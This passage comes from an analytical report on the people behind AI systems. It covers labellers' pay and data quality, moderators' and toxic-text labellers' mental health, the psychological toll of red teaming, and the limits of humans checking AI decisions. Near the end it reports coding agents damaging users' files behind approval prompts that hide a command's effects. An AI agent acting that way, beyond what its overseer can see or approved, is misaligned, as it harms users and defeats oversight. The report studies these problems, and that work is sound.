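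The same Outlier worker described a red-teaming task that paid nothing unless the worker made the AI fail within two hours. Someone paid this way has good reason to reuse an attack that already works, or to call a borderline answer a failure. A developer who accepted the results without question could learn little about rarer faults. The interview shows that the incentive existed, but not how many workers acted on it.

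Instructions were another common complaint. Only 14% of the workers said their employer's performance metrics were completely clear, and 46% said they got tasks they weren't trained for at least several times a week. One worker at GlobalLogic, which supplies raters to Google, had to be 97% accurate using documents that didn't cover many of the answers. In 2023, Google told raters that they did "not need to perform a rigorous fact check" of its chatbot Bard, according to Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*. One of Google's training examples for raters involved doses of a blood pressure drug. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that in late 2024 Google also stopped encouraging raters to skip specialised answers they couldn't judge and asked them to rate the parts they understood.

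The survey probably overstates how common these problems are, because the organisers recruited people through social media and worker networks, and those with complaints may be more likely to respond. GlobalLogic declined to comment to The Nation (2025) for an article on Google's raters. Telus told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that it has a "comprehensive well-being framework" and offers unlimited wellness breaks, which doesn't address the complaint about unpaid minutes.

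Studies of data quality suggest that time and pay matter, but none isolates their effect. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who spent longer checking AI suggestions were more accurate, perhaps because careful people work slowly. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) compared outside workers paid per conversation with staff paid by the hour. The researchers say that paying per conversation encourages quantity and can hurt quality. Automated warnings that the worker hadn't followed the instructions appeared on 74% of the outside workers' conversations that staff rejected and on 60% of those that staff accepted, often after editing them. Staff may also have favoured their own way of working.

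Rates of unusable work vary widely. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), workers rated AI answers to job tasks, and researchers threw out and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected, for reasons including repetitive ratings, contradictory answers and very little time on the page. In *SimulatorArena* (2025), researchers paid about $20 an hour to workers with a long record of approved tasks, and marked about 6% of them as low quality. These figures aren't directly comparable because one is a share of data and the other a share of workers. The tasks and checks also differed, so higher pay doesn't necessarily explain the gap. Still, developers who skip such checks may be training on labels that a careful researcher would discard.

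### Labellers who ask a chatbot

A labeller short of time can also get a chatbot to do the work. In 2023 Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers used a language model. Summarising takes much more effort than choosing between two answers, so the rate for preference labels could be lower.

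Several OpenAI contractors lost their jobs for using AI to help train the company's models, Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. One contractor said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026). These reports show that the practice exists, but they don't give the share of workers who do it or the share of labels affected.

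Workers who use AI to do their tasks are difficult to catch. Under the project's guidelines, reviewers were not to use AI detectors, because they are unreliable, but to look for patterns such as repetitive wording and unusually fast work. Reviewers also had to keep their reasons for suspicion secret so that workers couldn't learn to hide the signs. This secrecy may help catch cheats, but it also means an honest worker with a formal writing style can't know what to change.

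*When AI Gives Advice* (2025) describes stricter precautions. The researchers disabled copy and paste, told their 161 participants not to use outside tools and excluded anyone who rushed through more than half the rating screens. A detector then found very little AI-written text in the participants' comments. The researchers acknowledge that detectors can be wrong, and the study had no comparison group to show whether the precautions were responsible. A detector also can't check ratings, which contain no text, so it would miss someone who read a chatbot's verdict on a phone and clicked the same answer.

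Such labels could look unusually good in a quality check. Suppose three people label each pair of answers, and 40% of all labellers copy the same chatbot's choice. In 35% of groups, at least two of the three will be copying, so the chatbot's choice will win the majority vote. An honest labeller in one of those groups who disagrees with the chatbot will get a lower accuracy score.

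## How much psychological harm does moderation do, and what causes it?

Quotas and insecure contracts may harm moderators' mental health as well as the quality of their decisions, and some moderators spend their shifts watching murders, suicides and child abuse. Surveys have repeatedly found high levels of distress among moderators. It is much less certain how many have a psychiatric disorder, or how much of the distress comes from the material rather than the employer or life outside work.

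*The psychological impacts of content moderation on content moderators* (Spence and Bifulco, 2023) reports harms described in interviews with 11 moderators whose work included child sexual abuse material. Everyday situations that resembled the material could set off intrusive thoughts of it. Moderators also avoided children and became cynical, anxious or detached.

These are typical symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and of secondary traumatic stress, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering. The DSM-5, the American manual for diagnosing mental disorders, lists repeated exposure to the details of other people's trauma as a possible cause of PTSD. But it excludes exposure through pictures and video unless it is part of the person's job (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025, *I've Seen Enough*). A moderator who watches videos of killings at work can therefore qualify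 for the diagnosis.

### Four studies of moderators' mental health

Three of the main surveys used the CORE-10, a ten-question measure of a person's distress over the past week. Each answer scores 0 to 4. A total of 11 or more suggests a clinical problem, the "moderate-to-severe" band starts at about 20, and 25 or more is severe.

Three of the studies used the same questionnaire. Spence and colleagues (2024) ran the earliest, *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*. Spence and DeMarco (2025) repeated the survey at a single company in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, and Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the questionnaire in Africa in *Beyond Content Exposure*. Gauthier and colleagues used separate questionnaires for PTSD and depression, and added diagnostic interviews for a small group.

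| Study | Sample | Recruitment | Measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spence and colleagues | 188 moderators, more in Europe than anywhere else | Professional networks, social media, word of mouth | CORE-10 | 53% in the clinical range |
| Spence and DeMarco | 160 of about 200 moderators at one company | Link passed on by company staff | CORE-10 | 24% with moderate to severe distress |
| Gauthier and colleagues, international | 166 moderators | Emails to contractors' staff | PTSD and depression questionnaires | 26% with probable PTSD |
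| Gauthier and colleagues, US | 19 moderators and 26 other technology workers | Emails, social media, flyers | Questionnaires and interviews | PTSD in 26% of moderators by questionnaire, 5% by interview |
| Abdelkadir and colleagues | 134 current and former moderators in Africa | Online groups for moderators | CORE-10 | 55% in the two highest distress bands |

The table's 24% and 55% are based on different cut-offs. Spence and DeMarco sorted everyone into three groups: healthy, low to mild, and moderate to severe. Their 24% is the moderate to severe group, so it must include people with moderate distress, whom Abdelkadir and colleagues left out of their 55%. With the same cut-off, the gap between the two samples would be wider.

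The studies also differ on what CORE-10 score is normal. Abdelkadir and colleagues put the general population's average at 9.9, while Spence and DeMarco cite a study of 535 adults who averaged 4.7. The moderators at Spence and DeMarco's company averaged 10.7, which is close to the first figure but more than double the second.

### Who answers a survey about trauma?

Spence and colleagues asked moderators to share the survey with coworkers, and 213 people started it. Nobody knows how many others saw the link and ignored it. Moderators traumatised by the job may have been keener to take part, and because the survey was anonymous, there is no way to confirm that everyone who answered was a moderator. The 53% therefore shows that many moderators are in distress, but it isn't a reliable estimate for the whole workforce.

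Spence and DeMarco largely avoided this problem because they knew how many people could have answered. About 39 of their 160 participants had moderate to severe distress. The true share at the company would be about 20% if none of the roughly 40 colleagues who didn't respond had that level of distress, and about 40% if all of them did.

But that range applies only to one company, which moderates content for the entertainment industry. Only 29% of its moderators said they saw distressing material every day. Of the 89 who had moved there from customer support, half said their wellbeing had improved. Company staff distributed the survey, so some moderators may have played down their symptoms despite the promise of anonymity. The paper's abstract gives the share with moderate to severe distress as "over a quarter", slightly more than the 24.4% in its results.

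Surveys of current employees can also miss the people who suffered most, if those people have already quit. This limitation applies to Spence and DeMarco's study and the two by Gauthier and colleagues.

### Five probable cases, one diagnosis

Gauthier and colleagues, psychologists at the University of Washington with funding from Microsoft, first surveyed 166 moderators in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. The moderators spent an average of three hours a day on potentially distressing material and reported about 13 work-related intrusive memories in the previous two weeks. Of the full sample, 25.9% scored above the cut-off for probable PTSD and 48.5% above the cut-off for probable depression. Among the 90 people who reported a qualifying trauma, the share with probable PTSD was 47.8%.

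The team then recruited 45 people in the Seattle area. Nineteen were moderators, and 26 were data labellers or technology support workers who didn't expect to see disturbing material. The two groups had similar pay, education and working hours. Trained interviewers assessed everyone at the start and tried to reassess them three months later.

| At the start of the study | Moderators | Labellers and support staff |
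|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD, by questionnaire | 26% | 15% |
| Current PTSD, by interview | 1 of 19 | 0 of 26 |
| Probable depression, by questionnaire | 42% | 31% |
| Current mood disorder, by interview | 3 of 19 | 0 of 26 |
| Major depression at some point in life, by interview | 58% | 27% |
| Moderate or worse physical symptoms, such as headaches | 89% | 50% |
| Hazardous drinking | 11% | 38% |

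Moderators did worse on every measure except drinking, but the differences in PTSD and depression on the questionnaires could be due to chance. Gauthier and colleagues report that moderators were eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder, but only three people had one, all of them moderators. Even if the job made no difference, all three would be moderators about 7% of the time. The difference in lifetime depression is harder to dismiss, but some of those moderators may have been depressed before they took the job. After three months, the groups no longer differed reliably in depression or physical symptoms.

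The study's most striking result is the gap in interviewers' ratings of PTSD symptoms, which averaged 5.6 for moderators and 0.04 for the comparison group on a scale from 0 to 80. Much of this gap seems to come from the procedure, because interviewers rated symptoms only for people with a qualifying trauma. This group included all 19 moderators but only one of the 26 comparison workers. That worker scored 1, which averages to 0.04 across all 26, so the study apparently counted the other 25 as zeros. The ratings don't show how many symptoms those 25 would have reported if asked.

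The questionnaire also identified five moderators with probable PTSD, while the interviewers diagnosed only one. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (Gonzalez and Matias, 2024) explains that clinicians use screening questionnaires to decide who needs further evaluation. A score alone can't confirm or rule out a disorder.

When a disorder is uncommon, false positives can make up most of the high scores, just as they can make up most of the posts a moderator flags. If 50 of 1,000 moderators have PTSD, and a questionnaire flags 40 of them along with 190 of the others, the measured rate of probable PTSD would be 23%, but only about one in six of the people flagged would have it. These error rates are illustrative, and 19 moderators are too few to estimate the real ones, but they show how a rate near 26% by questionnaire is compatible with about 5% by interview.

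This makes it misleading to compare the 26% with the general-population rates that Gauthier and colleagues cite, which range from 0.2% to 8.4%. The labellers and support staff are a better comparison because they answered the same questions, and their rate of 15% was also above the general-population range.

### Former moderators in Africa

Abdelkadir and colleagues surveyed moderators from 12 African countries, most of whom had worked on Facebook, Instagram or TikTok for outsourcing firms. Of the 134 participants, 55% fell into the two highest distress bands, including 35% with severe distress. Two thirds said they saw distressing content several times a day, and 28% were using drugs or medication to cope.

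According to the paper, 78% of the Meta moderators were in the two highest bands, compared with 47% of the TikTok moderators. But all 49 Meta participants had already left the job, while more than half of the TikTok participants were still working. The researchers did not recruit current Meta moderators because they feared those moderators might face scrutiny for taking part.

The 47% appears to cover only former TikTok moderators, since it matches 16 of the 34 in that group. Including current TikTok moderators, the share is 30 of 78, or 38%. The published comparison therefore includes only people who had left, which makes it fairer than it first looks.

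The comparison still doesn't show that Meta's work is more harmful. The two groups may have left at different times and for different reasons, and some former Meta moderators had taken legal action. One said that other moderation employers wouldn't hire somebody who had sued. When the researchers accounted for exposure, current employment, medication and several other factors, CORE-10 scores differed by only 0.6 points between platforms, well within the range of chance. That result doesn't rule out greater harm at Meta, because medication can be a result of the harm, and adjusting for it can hide a real difference.

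Former TikTok moderators averaged 21.1 on the CORE-10, against 17.2 for current ones. Abdelkadir and colleagues interpret this as lasting damage, and former moderators told them about flashbacks and fears that continued long after they left. One woman who had removed videos of violence against women no longer went out for evening walks. But the most distressed moderators may also be the first to leave, and losing the job brings problems of its own. Former moderators who had found other work scored about four points lower than those who hadn't. Researchers would have to follow the same people before, during and after the job to separate these explanations.

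African moderators also scored about 11 points higher on average than the moderators at Spence and DeMarco's company. Some of this gap probably comes from differences in who was sampled. At the company, 29% of moderators had daily exposure, which was associated with scores about 4.6 points higher. If every African participant had daily exposure, that would account for 3.3 points of the gap. Former moderators made up 62% of the African sample and scored about 3.9 points higher than current ones, which would account for another 2.4 points.

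Worse material, worse working conditions, the way researchers recruited participants and differences in how people in different places answer the same questions could all contribute to the remaining gap, which is roughly half the original. Gonzalez and Matias reviewed 143 studies that tested mental health measures in related occupations, such as social work and nursing. They found 12 measures that researchers could adapt for content reviewers, but little evidence that these measures are valid in many of the places where moderators work. Researchers had tested one leading scale for secondary traumatic stress in only three languages and five countries. Its questions also assume that workers can choose their cases, which many moderators can't.

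### Does more exposure do more harm?

All three CORE-10 surveys found more distress among moderators who saw disturbing material more often. At Spence and DeMarco's company, about 65% of moderators with daily exposure scored in the clinical range, compared with 34% of the rest (calculated from the published figures). In the African survey, each step up a seven-level frequency scale was associated with a CORE-10 score 0.9 points higher, a difference of 5.4 points between the lowest and highest levels.

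Gauthier and colleagues, by contrast, found that how many hours a day people spent on distressing material did not reliably predict PTSD or depression. They suggest that the hours may have varied too little. Most of their moderators spent about four hours a day or less on such material, possibly because employers set limits. Comparing two hours a day with four can easily miss an effect that appears when comparing daily exposure with rare exposure, so the two results are compatible.

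The link with frequency doesn't prove that exposure causes the harm. The surveys relied on moderators' own reports of how often they saw something distressing, and someone who is already anxious or depressed may find more posts in the same queue distressing. A better study would use company records to count the violent posts in each moderator's queue.

The symptoms are stronger evidence that the material contributes to the harm. Low pay and rude managers can make people depressed, but they don't explain why moderators have intrusive thoughts about child abuse or avoid children.

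Researchers have also tested whether judging an image does more harm than just looking at it. A moderator has to think about what an image means, which might strengthen the memory of it. *The role of decision making in the negative impact of content moderation* (2026) reports three experiments with 668 participants in total. In the first two, the researchers randomly assigned participants to make decisions about either the content or the composition of negative images. In the third, the comparison group only looked at the images. Participants recorded any intrusive memories and rated their mood and anxiety.

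| Experiment | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Content decisions or composition decisions | Fewer and less upsetting intrusive memories after content decisions |
| 2 | Same as experiment 1 | No difference |
| 3 | Content decisions or only viewing | Mood worsened more after only viewing |

None of the experiments found that making decisions about content added harm. The apparent benefit in the first is weak evidence because it disappeared when the researchers repeated the comparison. Because they used random assignment, the experiments are better evidence about cause than any of the surveys, but they address a much narrower question. They can't show what happens after a year of reviewing hundreds of images a day, or when a wrong decision could get someone fired.

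### The case for workplace conditions

Spence and colleagues found less distress among moderators who talked to supportive colleagues and got feedback about how their work helped users. Those who felt bad about taking breaks were more distressed. Once the researchers accounted for these three factors, the link between exposure and distress was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that a good working environment can protect moderators from the effects of the material.

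Supportive colleagues may plausibly protect moderators from distress, but the analysis doesn't test this directly. The same result could appear if moderators with the worst queues also have the worst workplaces, or if distressing material makes people withdraw from their colleagues. In the second case, exposure would still be the original cause. To test for protection, researchers would have to check whether the same exposure is associated with less distress among moderators who have supportive colleagues. An effect can also lose statistical significance without disappearing, especially in a survey this small.

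Gauthier and colleagues found more depression among moderators who thought their company cared little about wellness, in both the international and US samples. But depressed people may judge their employer more harshly, and moderators' views of how much their company cared didn't predict depression three months later.

The African interviews describe harms that are difficult to attribute to mood. Abdelkadir and colleagues interviewed 15 moderators. Some had answered advertisements for "customer service" or "translation" and learned what the job was only when training began. Many had moved to another country for it. When their work permits expired and weren't renewed, some couldn't safely travel home, and one described his fear whenever he saw a police officer. Others struggled to pay rent. Non-disclosure agreements and the stigma of watching sexual or violent videos kept them from talking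 to their families.

An expired permit would frighten anyone, regardless of the content they reviewed. The CORE-10 measures general distress, so a moderator who has nightmares about a beheading could get the same score as one who can't sleep for fear of deportation. The interviews are good evidence that working conditions add to the harm, but they can't be used to measure how much.

### Can coping explain the difference?

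Some moderators remain well despite daily exposure. At the company Spence and DeMarco studied, 16 of the 46 moderators who saw distressing material every day scored below the clinical range. Differences in coping may be one reason. Moderators who tackled problems directly were less distressed, while those who relied on avoidance, such as denial or substance use, were more distressed. Gauthier and colleagues also linked avoidance to depression in both their samples.

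However, avoidance is itself a symptom of PTSD, so these studies may partly be measuring the same thing twice. The same problem affects the strongest predictor Gauthier and colleagues found, how often people had negative thoughts such as "I am a failure", because someone who often thinks this way may already be depressed.

In the US group, people with more negative thoughts at the start had worse PTSD and depression symptoms three months later. But the analysis did not adjust for how severe their symptoms already were, so it does not show whether the thoughts or the symptoms came first. The result would have been the same if these people were depressed at both times.

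Coping is therefore the weakest of the three explanations for why moderators suffer, though it may help explain why some suffer more than others. The material and the workplace probably both do harm, and current studies can't show which does more. To find out, researchers could assess new moderators before their first shift, record what they see and follow them after they leave. They could also compare similar queues at employers with different conditions. Gauthier and colleagues call for long-term research of this kind and trials of changes to the work.

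### Diagnoses and settlements

Legal cases often involve individual diagnoses because courts have to decide who is responsible for harm to particular people. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle claims by moderators in the United States. The settlement ended the case without a court ruling on whether the job caused the moderators' illnesses, although Abdelkadir and colleagues describe it as a court award. It shows that Facebook preferred paying to continuing the case, but not how many moderators had PTSD.

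According to Spence and DeMarco, a Spanish court ruled that one moderator's work caused their mental health condition. The ruling establishes cause only in that person's case.

The largest set of diagnoses comes from Kenya. Abdelkadir and colleagues cite a December 2024 Guardian report that more than 140 Facebook moderators there had been diagnosed with severe PTSD, which a medical report attributed to graphic content such as murders, suicides and child sexual abuse. Interviewers in the Seattle study found one current case. The Kenyan figure can't be used to estimate prevalence without knowing how many moderators the doctors examined and how they chose them, and moderators who seek damages are more likely than their colleagues to be ill.

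Attributing the harm to graphic content also needs some caution. A psychiatrist can establish that a patient has flashbacks to a particular video, which is good evidence that the video contributed. It is much harder to tell whether the patient would have recovered with better pay, a valid work permit or confidential counselling.

The Kenyan dispute has lasted for years. In 2023, Hellerstein reported moderators' demands that technology companies face up to the human cost of the work (*In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*). In a separate claim, 30 former moderators are suing Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings, or about $28 million (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). Nabiswa reports that more than 100 former workers are seeking accountability for working conditions (*Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost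 of digital labour*).

*Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the legal fight was still going on in mid-November 2026. The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, was calling for compensation, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing. One of the main legal questions is whether Meta can be responsible for the welfare of moderators it never formally employed.

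## Are people who label, test and read AI outputs harmed in the same way?

In November 2021 OpenAI began sending graphic text to Sama, the outsourcing firm whose Kenyan staff also moderated Facebook. OpenAI needed labelled examples of toxic text to build a filter to stop ChatGPT from producing it. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) describes the project, based on hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with four Sama workers.

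About three dozen people worked on it, in separate teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. They read passages of around 100 to more than 1,000 words, some of which described child sexual abuse, murder, torture or suicide in detail. All four workers told Perrigo that the job had mentally scarred them. One had recurring visions of a scene of sexual abuse that he had only read about. Moderators who view child abuse images describe similar intrusive memories.

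The companies dispute much of what the workers said about their conditions.

| | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Hourly pay after tax | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; one worker said managers repeatedly refused individual sessions | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, available at any time |

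OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets. It also said it had understood that Sama limited exposure to explicit material and let workers decline any task without penalty.

The labellers had two to four minutes per passage by their own count, and nearly eight by Sama's. Christopher Gray, the Facebook moderator in Dublin, had at most a minute per item. The labellers therefore saw fewer items in a shift but spent longer on each.

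Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early. Perrigo attributes this to the traumatic nature of the work. But Sama had also just started collecting violent and sexual images for a separate OpenAI project, and says it cancelled because OpenAI then sent instructions that covered illegal categories. According to a billing document, the 1,400 images Sama delivered included some categorized as child sexual abuse. OpenAI says there was a miscommunication, and that it never wanted such images and didn't open the files. If Sama's explanation is right, we can't infer much from the cancellation about how the text affected its workers.

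The four interviews are good evidence that labelling text can cause lasting distress. They can't show how common that distress was, because nobody assessed the rest of the team.

### Labelling toxic text

A moderator can often judge a violent picture at a glance, and software can blur it first, but a labeller has to understand a text to label it. One Sama worker had to label a sexual story that opened with a rape but later made the victim's consent ambiguous. She asked OpenAI's researchers what to do, and Perrigo found no reply in the documents. However, text may be fiction, and the reader doesn't see a real victim.

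Two research teams building language models asked workers whether a task had affected their wellbeing more than similar tasks without harmful language. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, workers labelled toxic text. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, some workers judged whether a chatbot had broken a rule, and others tried to make it break one.

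| Source | Task | Answers | Felt worse than after similar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) | Labelling toxic text | Each worker's most negative answer | 62.3% |
| *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) | Judging dialogues against rules | 209 raters | 6.2% |
| Same study | Provoking the chatbot | 533 surveys | 2.3% |

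Part of the gap arises because the 2021 study surveyed most workers several times and counted only each worker's worst answer. Someone with a 6% chance of reporting that they feel worse in any one survey has a 46% chance of reporting it at least once in ten.

The workers in the 2022 study may also have seen little harmful language. In pilots of the provocation task, 106 of 120 people said they had seen none. Workers could skip topics, and the harmful material was mixed with harmless rules. The researchers thought this might have protected the workers but didn't test it.

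The 62.3% includes workers who felt only "a bit" worse than usual after reading insults, as well as those who couldn't sleep. Neither survey measured trauma, so they show that toxic text can make labelling more unpleasant, but not that it makes people ill.

### Writing the harmful request

A red-teamer has to write as an attacker would, get the model to give a harmful answer, document it and start again. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) call this "interactional labor" and argue that it carries its own risk, because taking part in something harmful, even in simulation, may cause moral injury. Moral injury is guilt or shame from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's moral beliefs.

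Their argument relies on evidence from other settings. American veterans who had killed in war had more PTSD symptoms than those who hadn't, even after researchers accounted for exposure to violence. Slaughterhouse workers report intrusive thoughts and higher rates of depression. In a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, participants gave electric shocks to a simulated learner and showed physical signs of stress, although they knew she wasn't real.

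Killing a person is very different from typing a prompt, so the virtual-reality experiment is the closest comparison. But participants felt less stress when the virtual learner communicated only by text, as most chatbots do, and stress during an experiment isn't the same as lasting harm.

Interviews with red-teamers offer more direct support. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) describes one who read white supremacist blogs to learn how the bloggers used language, then brought that language back to the team. It also reports that the better workers were at making a model misbehave, the worse they could feel about themselves. Another red-teamer liked using a prepared list of prompts because they could think, "okay, I didn't come up with this." This suggests that, at least for some people, it matters whether they wrote the prompts themselves.

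Zhang and colleagues also surveyed 67 moderators, labellers and red-teamers in 2023. Nightmares, flashbacks and intrusive thoughts were rare on average, at 2.6 on a seven-point scale. Participants with longer weekly exposure tended to sleep worse. However, only nine participants did any red teaming, and five of those also did other content work, so the averages are weak evidence about red teaming. The red-teamers typically spent 15 hours a week on the material, while most participants spent 30 to 40. Because of these shorter hours, red teaming could do less harm over a year even if each hour is more harmful.

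Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, assessed 20 students and graduates of regional universities in South Korea before and after a red-teaming task. Many Koreans regard people from these universities as inferior to people from universities in Seoul. The participants spent 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot express that stereotype, and judged 52 of their 82 attempts successful.

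On average, participants' distress rose by 1.08 times the standard deviation of their individual changes. If those changes followed a bell curve, about six in seven participants became more distressed. Participants also became more conscious of stigma and thought less of their group's standing, but their personal self-esteem didn't reliably change. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five of the 20 because their reactions were worrying. Even so, 14 would have liked more time, and participants described feeling empowered by the work.

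The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of writing the prompts from that of reading the answers. The researchers measured distress straight after the task, and the distress may have faded within hours. The participants attacked a model with stereotypes about themselves, so they may have been more distressed than professional red-teamers would be. But Kim and colleagues had excluded seven applicants who showed possible trauma symptoms, which may have lowered the distress they measured.

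### Is it worse to write attacks or to read them?

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic hired about 300 people to attack chatbots. They thought reviewing the transcripts might be riskier than writing the attacks, nearly the opposite of Pendse and colleagues' view. Attackers could keep to topics they felt able to handle, while reviewers got whatever someone else had written, although they could preview a transcript and skip it.

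The reviewers reported little distress. On a scale from 0 to 4, they averaged 0.31 for feeling upset and 0.24 for feeling ashamed. The survey asked about reviewing transcripts, not writing attacks, although Pendse and colleagues describe it as evidence that Anthropic's red-teamers felt positively about the work. It is also weak evidence about reviewing, because the 49 responses came from only 15 people. The researchers had chosen these reviewers because they already had a closer relationship with them, and the reviewers received the survey through a shared chat channel.

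The 2022 chatbot study in the table fits Anthropic's view slightly better. A worse effect was reported by 6.2% of raters and by attackers in 2.3% of their surveys, though a share of people and a share of surveys aren't directly comparable. Raters also had to read a dialogue before they could decide to skip it. Some attackers reported guilt, however. One wrote, "I do feel bad for some of the negative things I said", and the researchers then told participants that they understood such conversations might not reflect anyone's real beliefs.

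Being able to choose the topic may matter as much as whether a person writes or reads the material. In either role, someone who is allowed to stick to mild insults has an easier job than someone whose employer assigns them material about child abuse.

In January 2025, six people who had worked through Scale AI's platform Outlier sued the data-labelling company in a California federal court. They alleged that they had to write disturbing prompts about violence and abuse without proper psychological support, and that the work caused conditions including PTSD. Scale said that it gave workers advance notice of sensitive content and let them opt out. Moderators have brought similar claims against social media companies. The allegations alone don't establish that the work caused the illnesses.

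### Reading a stranger's crisis

Staff who read flagged conversations do the work most similar to moderation, but there is the least evidence about their health. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that had to review millions of ChatGPT messages and couldn't keep up with the disturbing ones. Sarah, who did this work, felt as though she was reading people's diaries.

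A much larger workforce reads ordinary chats. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, used leaked documents to show that people read users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that the prompts can contain sensitive personal details. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, reports that there are hundreds of these contractors. They should be exposed to less suicide and abuse than the safety team, because they aren't searching for dangerous conversations. The articles don't give a measured rate of distress, and neither group's mental health can be inferred from its size.

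Someone who reviews private chats may be the only other person who knows that a user is in crisis. Moderators also read about real people in crisis, but a post has an audience, and somebody else may already have responded to it. A long conversation can also show someone's state of mind getting worse message by message, which a single post rarely does.

Reading a conversation too late to intervene may add another burden. A reviewer who opens a suicidal conversation days after it ended can't tell whether an earlier reply would have helped. Pendse and colleagues include failure to prevent harm among the causes of moral injury, so their argument applies here at least as well as it does to red teaming. A reviewer who never learns what happened to the user also misses the feedback that was associated with lower distress among the moderators Spence and colleagues surveyed. It is reasonable to expect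 these reviewers to feel at least as much distress per disturbing item as text moderators do, but nobody appears to have tested this.

### Why workers may get no warning

Some labellers find out what a task contains only after starting it. *Locating Risk* (Qian, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 23 people who design such tasks for online workers, 16 of them in industry. The designers mostly felt responsible for workers' wellbeing, but they had no shared standard for deciding when a task was risky enough to need a warning.

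Many designers relied on their sense of what people can tolerate. One assumed that workers were used to harmful content because they used the internet. Another thought an accurate task description was enough. Some had company guidelines, but one said there would be "no consequences" for ignoring them. All the academic designers said their ethics boards had exempted their projects from the stricter rules for research on people.

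Some designers also gave little warning because they worried it would change people's answers or put off the workers they needed. If a task asks how offensive ordinary readers find a joke, for example, a warning about hate speech could prompt readers to look for it, and the most sensitive ones might leave. Other designers thought warnings improved the data, and one had noticed more short, vague answers after failing to warn people properly. The interviews don't show who is right, because nobody compared the same task with and without a warning.

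The designers' feedback systems can also hide harm. One platform offered a feedback form only to workers who finished the task, so anyone who quit in distress couldn't fill it in. One designer had stopped asking for feedback because they believed workers exaggerated their complaints. Another let workers leave at any time, but without pay, which gives an upset worker a reason to continue. Designers who hear no complaints may easily conclude that their tasks are harmless. One designer who did ask for feedback heard from a worker who said a task had given him PTSD.

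AI companies publish little about the people who do this work. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers released with their models. Only 15 (8%) covered the labour behind the data or content moderation. Outside researchers can test a model for bias, but they depend on the developer to learn how many people labelled violent text and in which countries. One developer told the team that companies often run social impact evaluations only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or regulators require them.

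### How much of the risk carries over?

Ordinary labelling is probably less risky than content moderation. Labellers and support staff mostly did better than moderators in the small Seattle study by Gauthier and colleagues. Someone who compares summaries of news articles all day may still suffer from low pay or impossible deadlines, but there's little reason to expect intrusive memories of the articles.

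The prediction is more likely to hold for people who work with graphic material. Sama's labellers read about the same kinds of abuse that moderators see, for the same type of employer, and one described a similar symptom. Reading this material to train a filter, rather than to remove a post, doesn't protect the reader. The studies of people who attack models or label toxic text didn't include diagnostic interviews, so we don't know how often such work leads to illness.

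Harm to red teamers is harder to predict from moderation research because moderators don't write the abuse they read. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) reported that there was little empirical research on the psychological effects of red teaming, and Kim and colleagues still called systematic research limited in 2026. To separate the effect of writing from that of reading, researchers could randomly assign some participants to attack a model and others to read the same conversations, then assess both groups that day and several weeks later. If the attackers had more guilt or intrusive memories, that would support the claim that writing harmful prompts adds a risk that studies of moderators can't measure.

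## Do people who check an AI's decisions catch its mistakes?

People who approve an AI agent's commands seldom see the sort of material that distresses red-teamers, but like anyone who oversees an AI system, they start from a recommendation and have to find a reason to reject it. A moderator who opens a reported post has to work out what it is without a proposed answer.

Suppose a bank's software recommends refusing a loan. A loan officer who reads the recommendation first may notice the late payments and overlook the steady income. Agreeing takes one click, but to disagree the officer must find an argument and perhaps defend it to a manager. The officer may also not know the fact that would expose the mistake, such as that a debt belongs to somebody else.

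People who supervise coding agents often lack information in the same way. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files, points out that approval prompts show commands but not their effects on the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. Uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of the reports, and automatic approval in 80.

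### How good does a checker have to be?

Checking can make decisions worse. Suppose an AI system is right about 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases. A reviewer corrects 30 of its 100 mistakes but also overturns 45 of its 900 correct decisions. That leaves 885 correct decisions, 15 fewer than the AI would have made alone.

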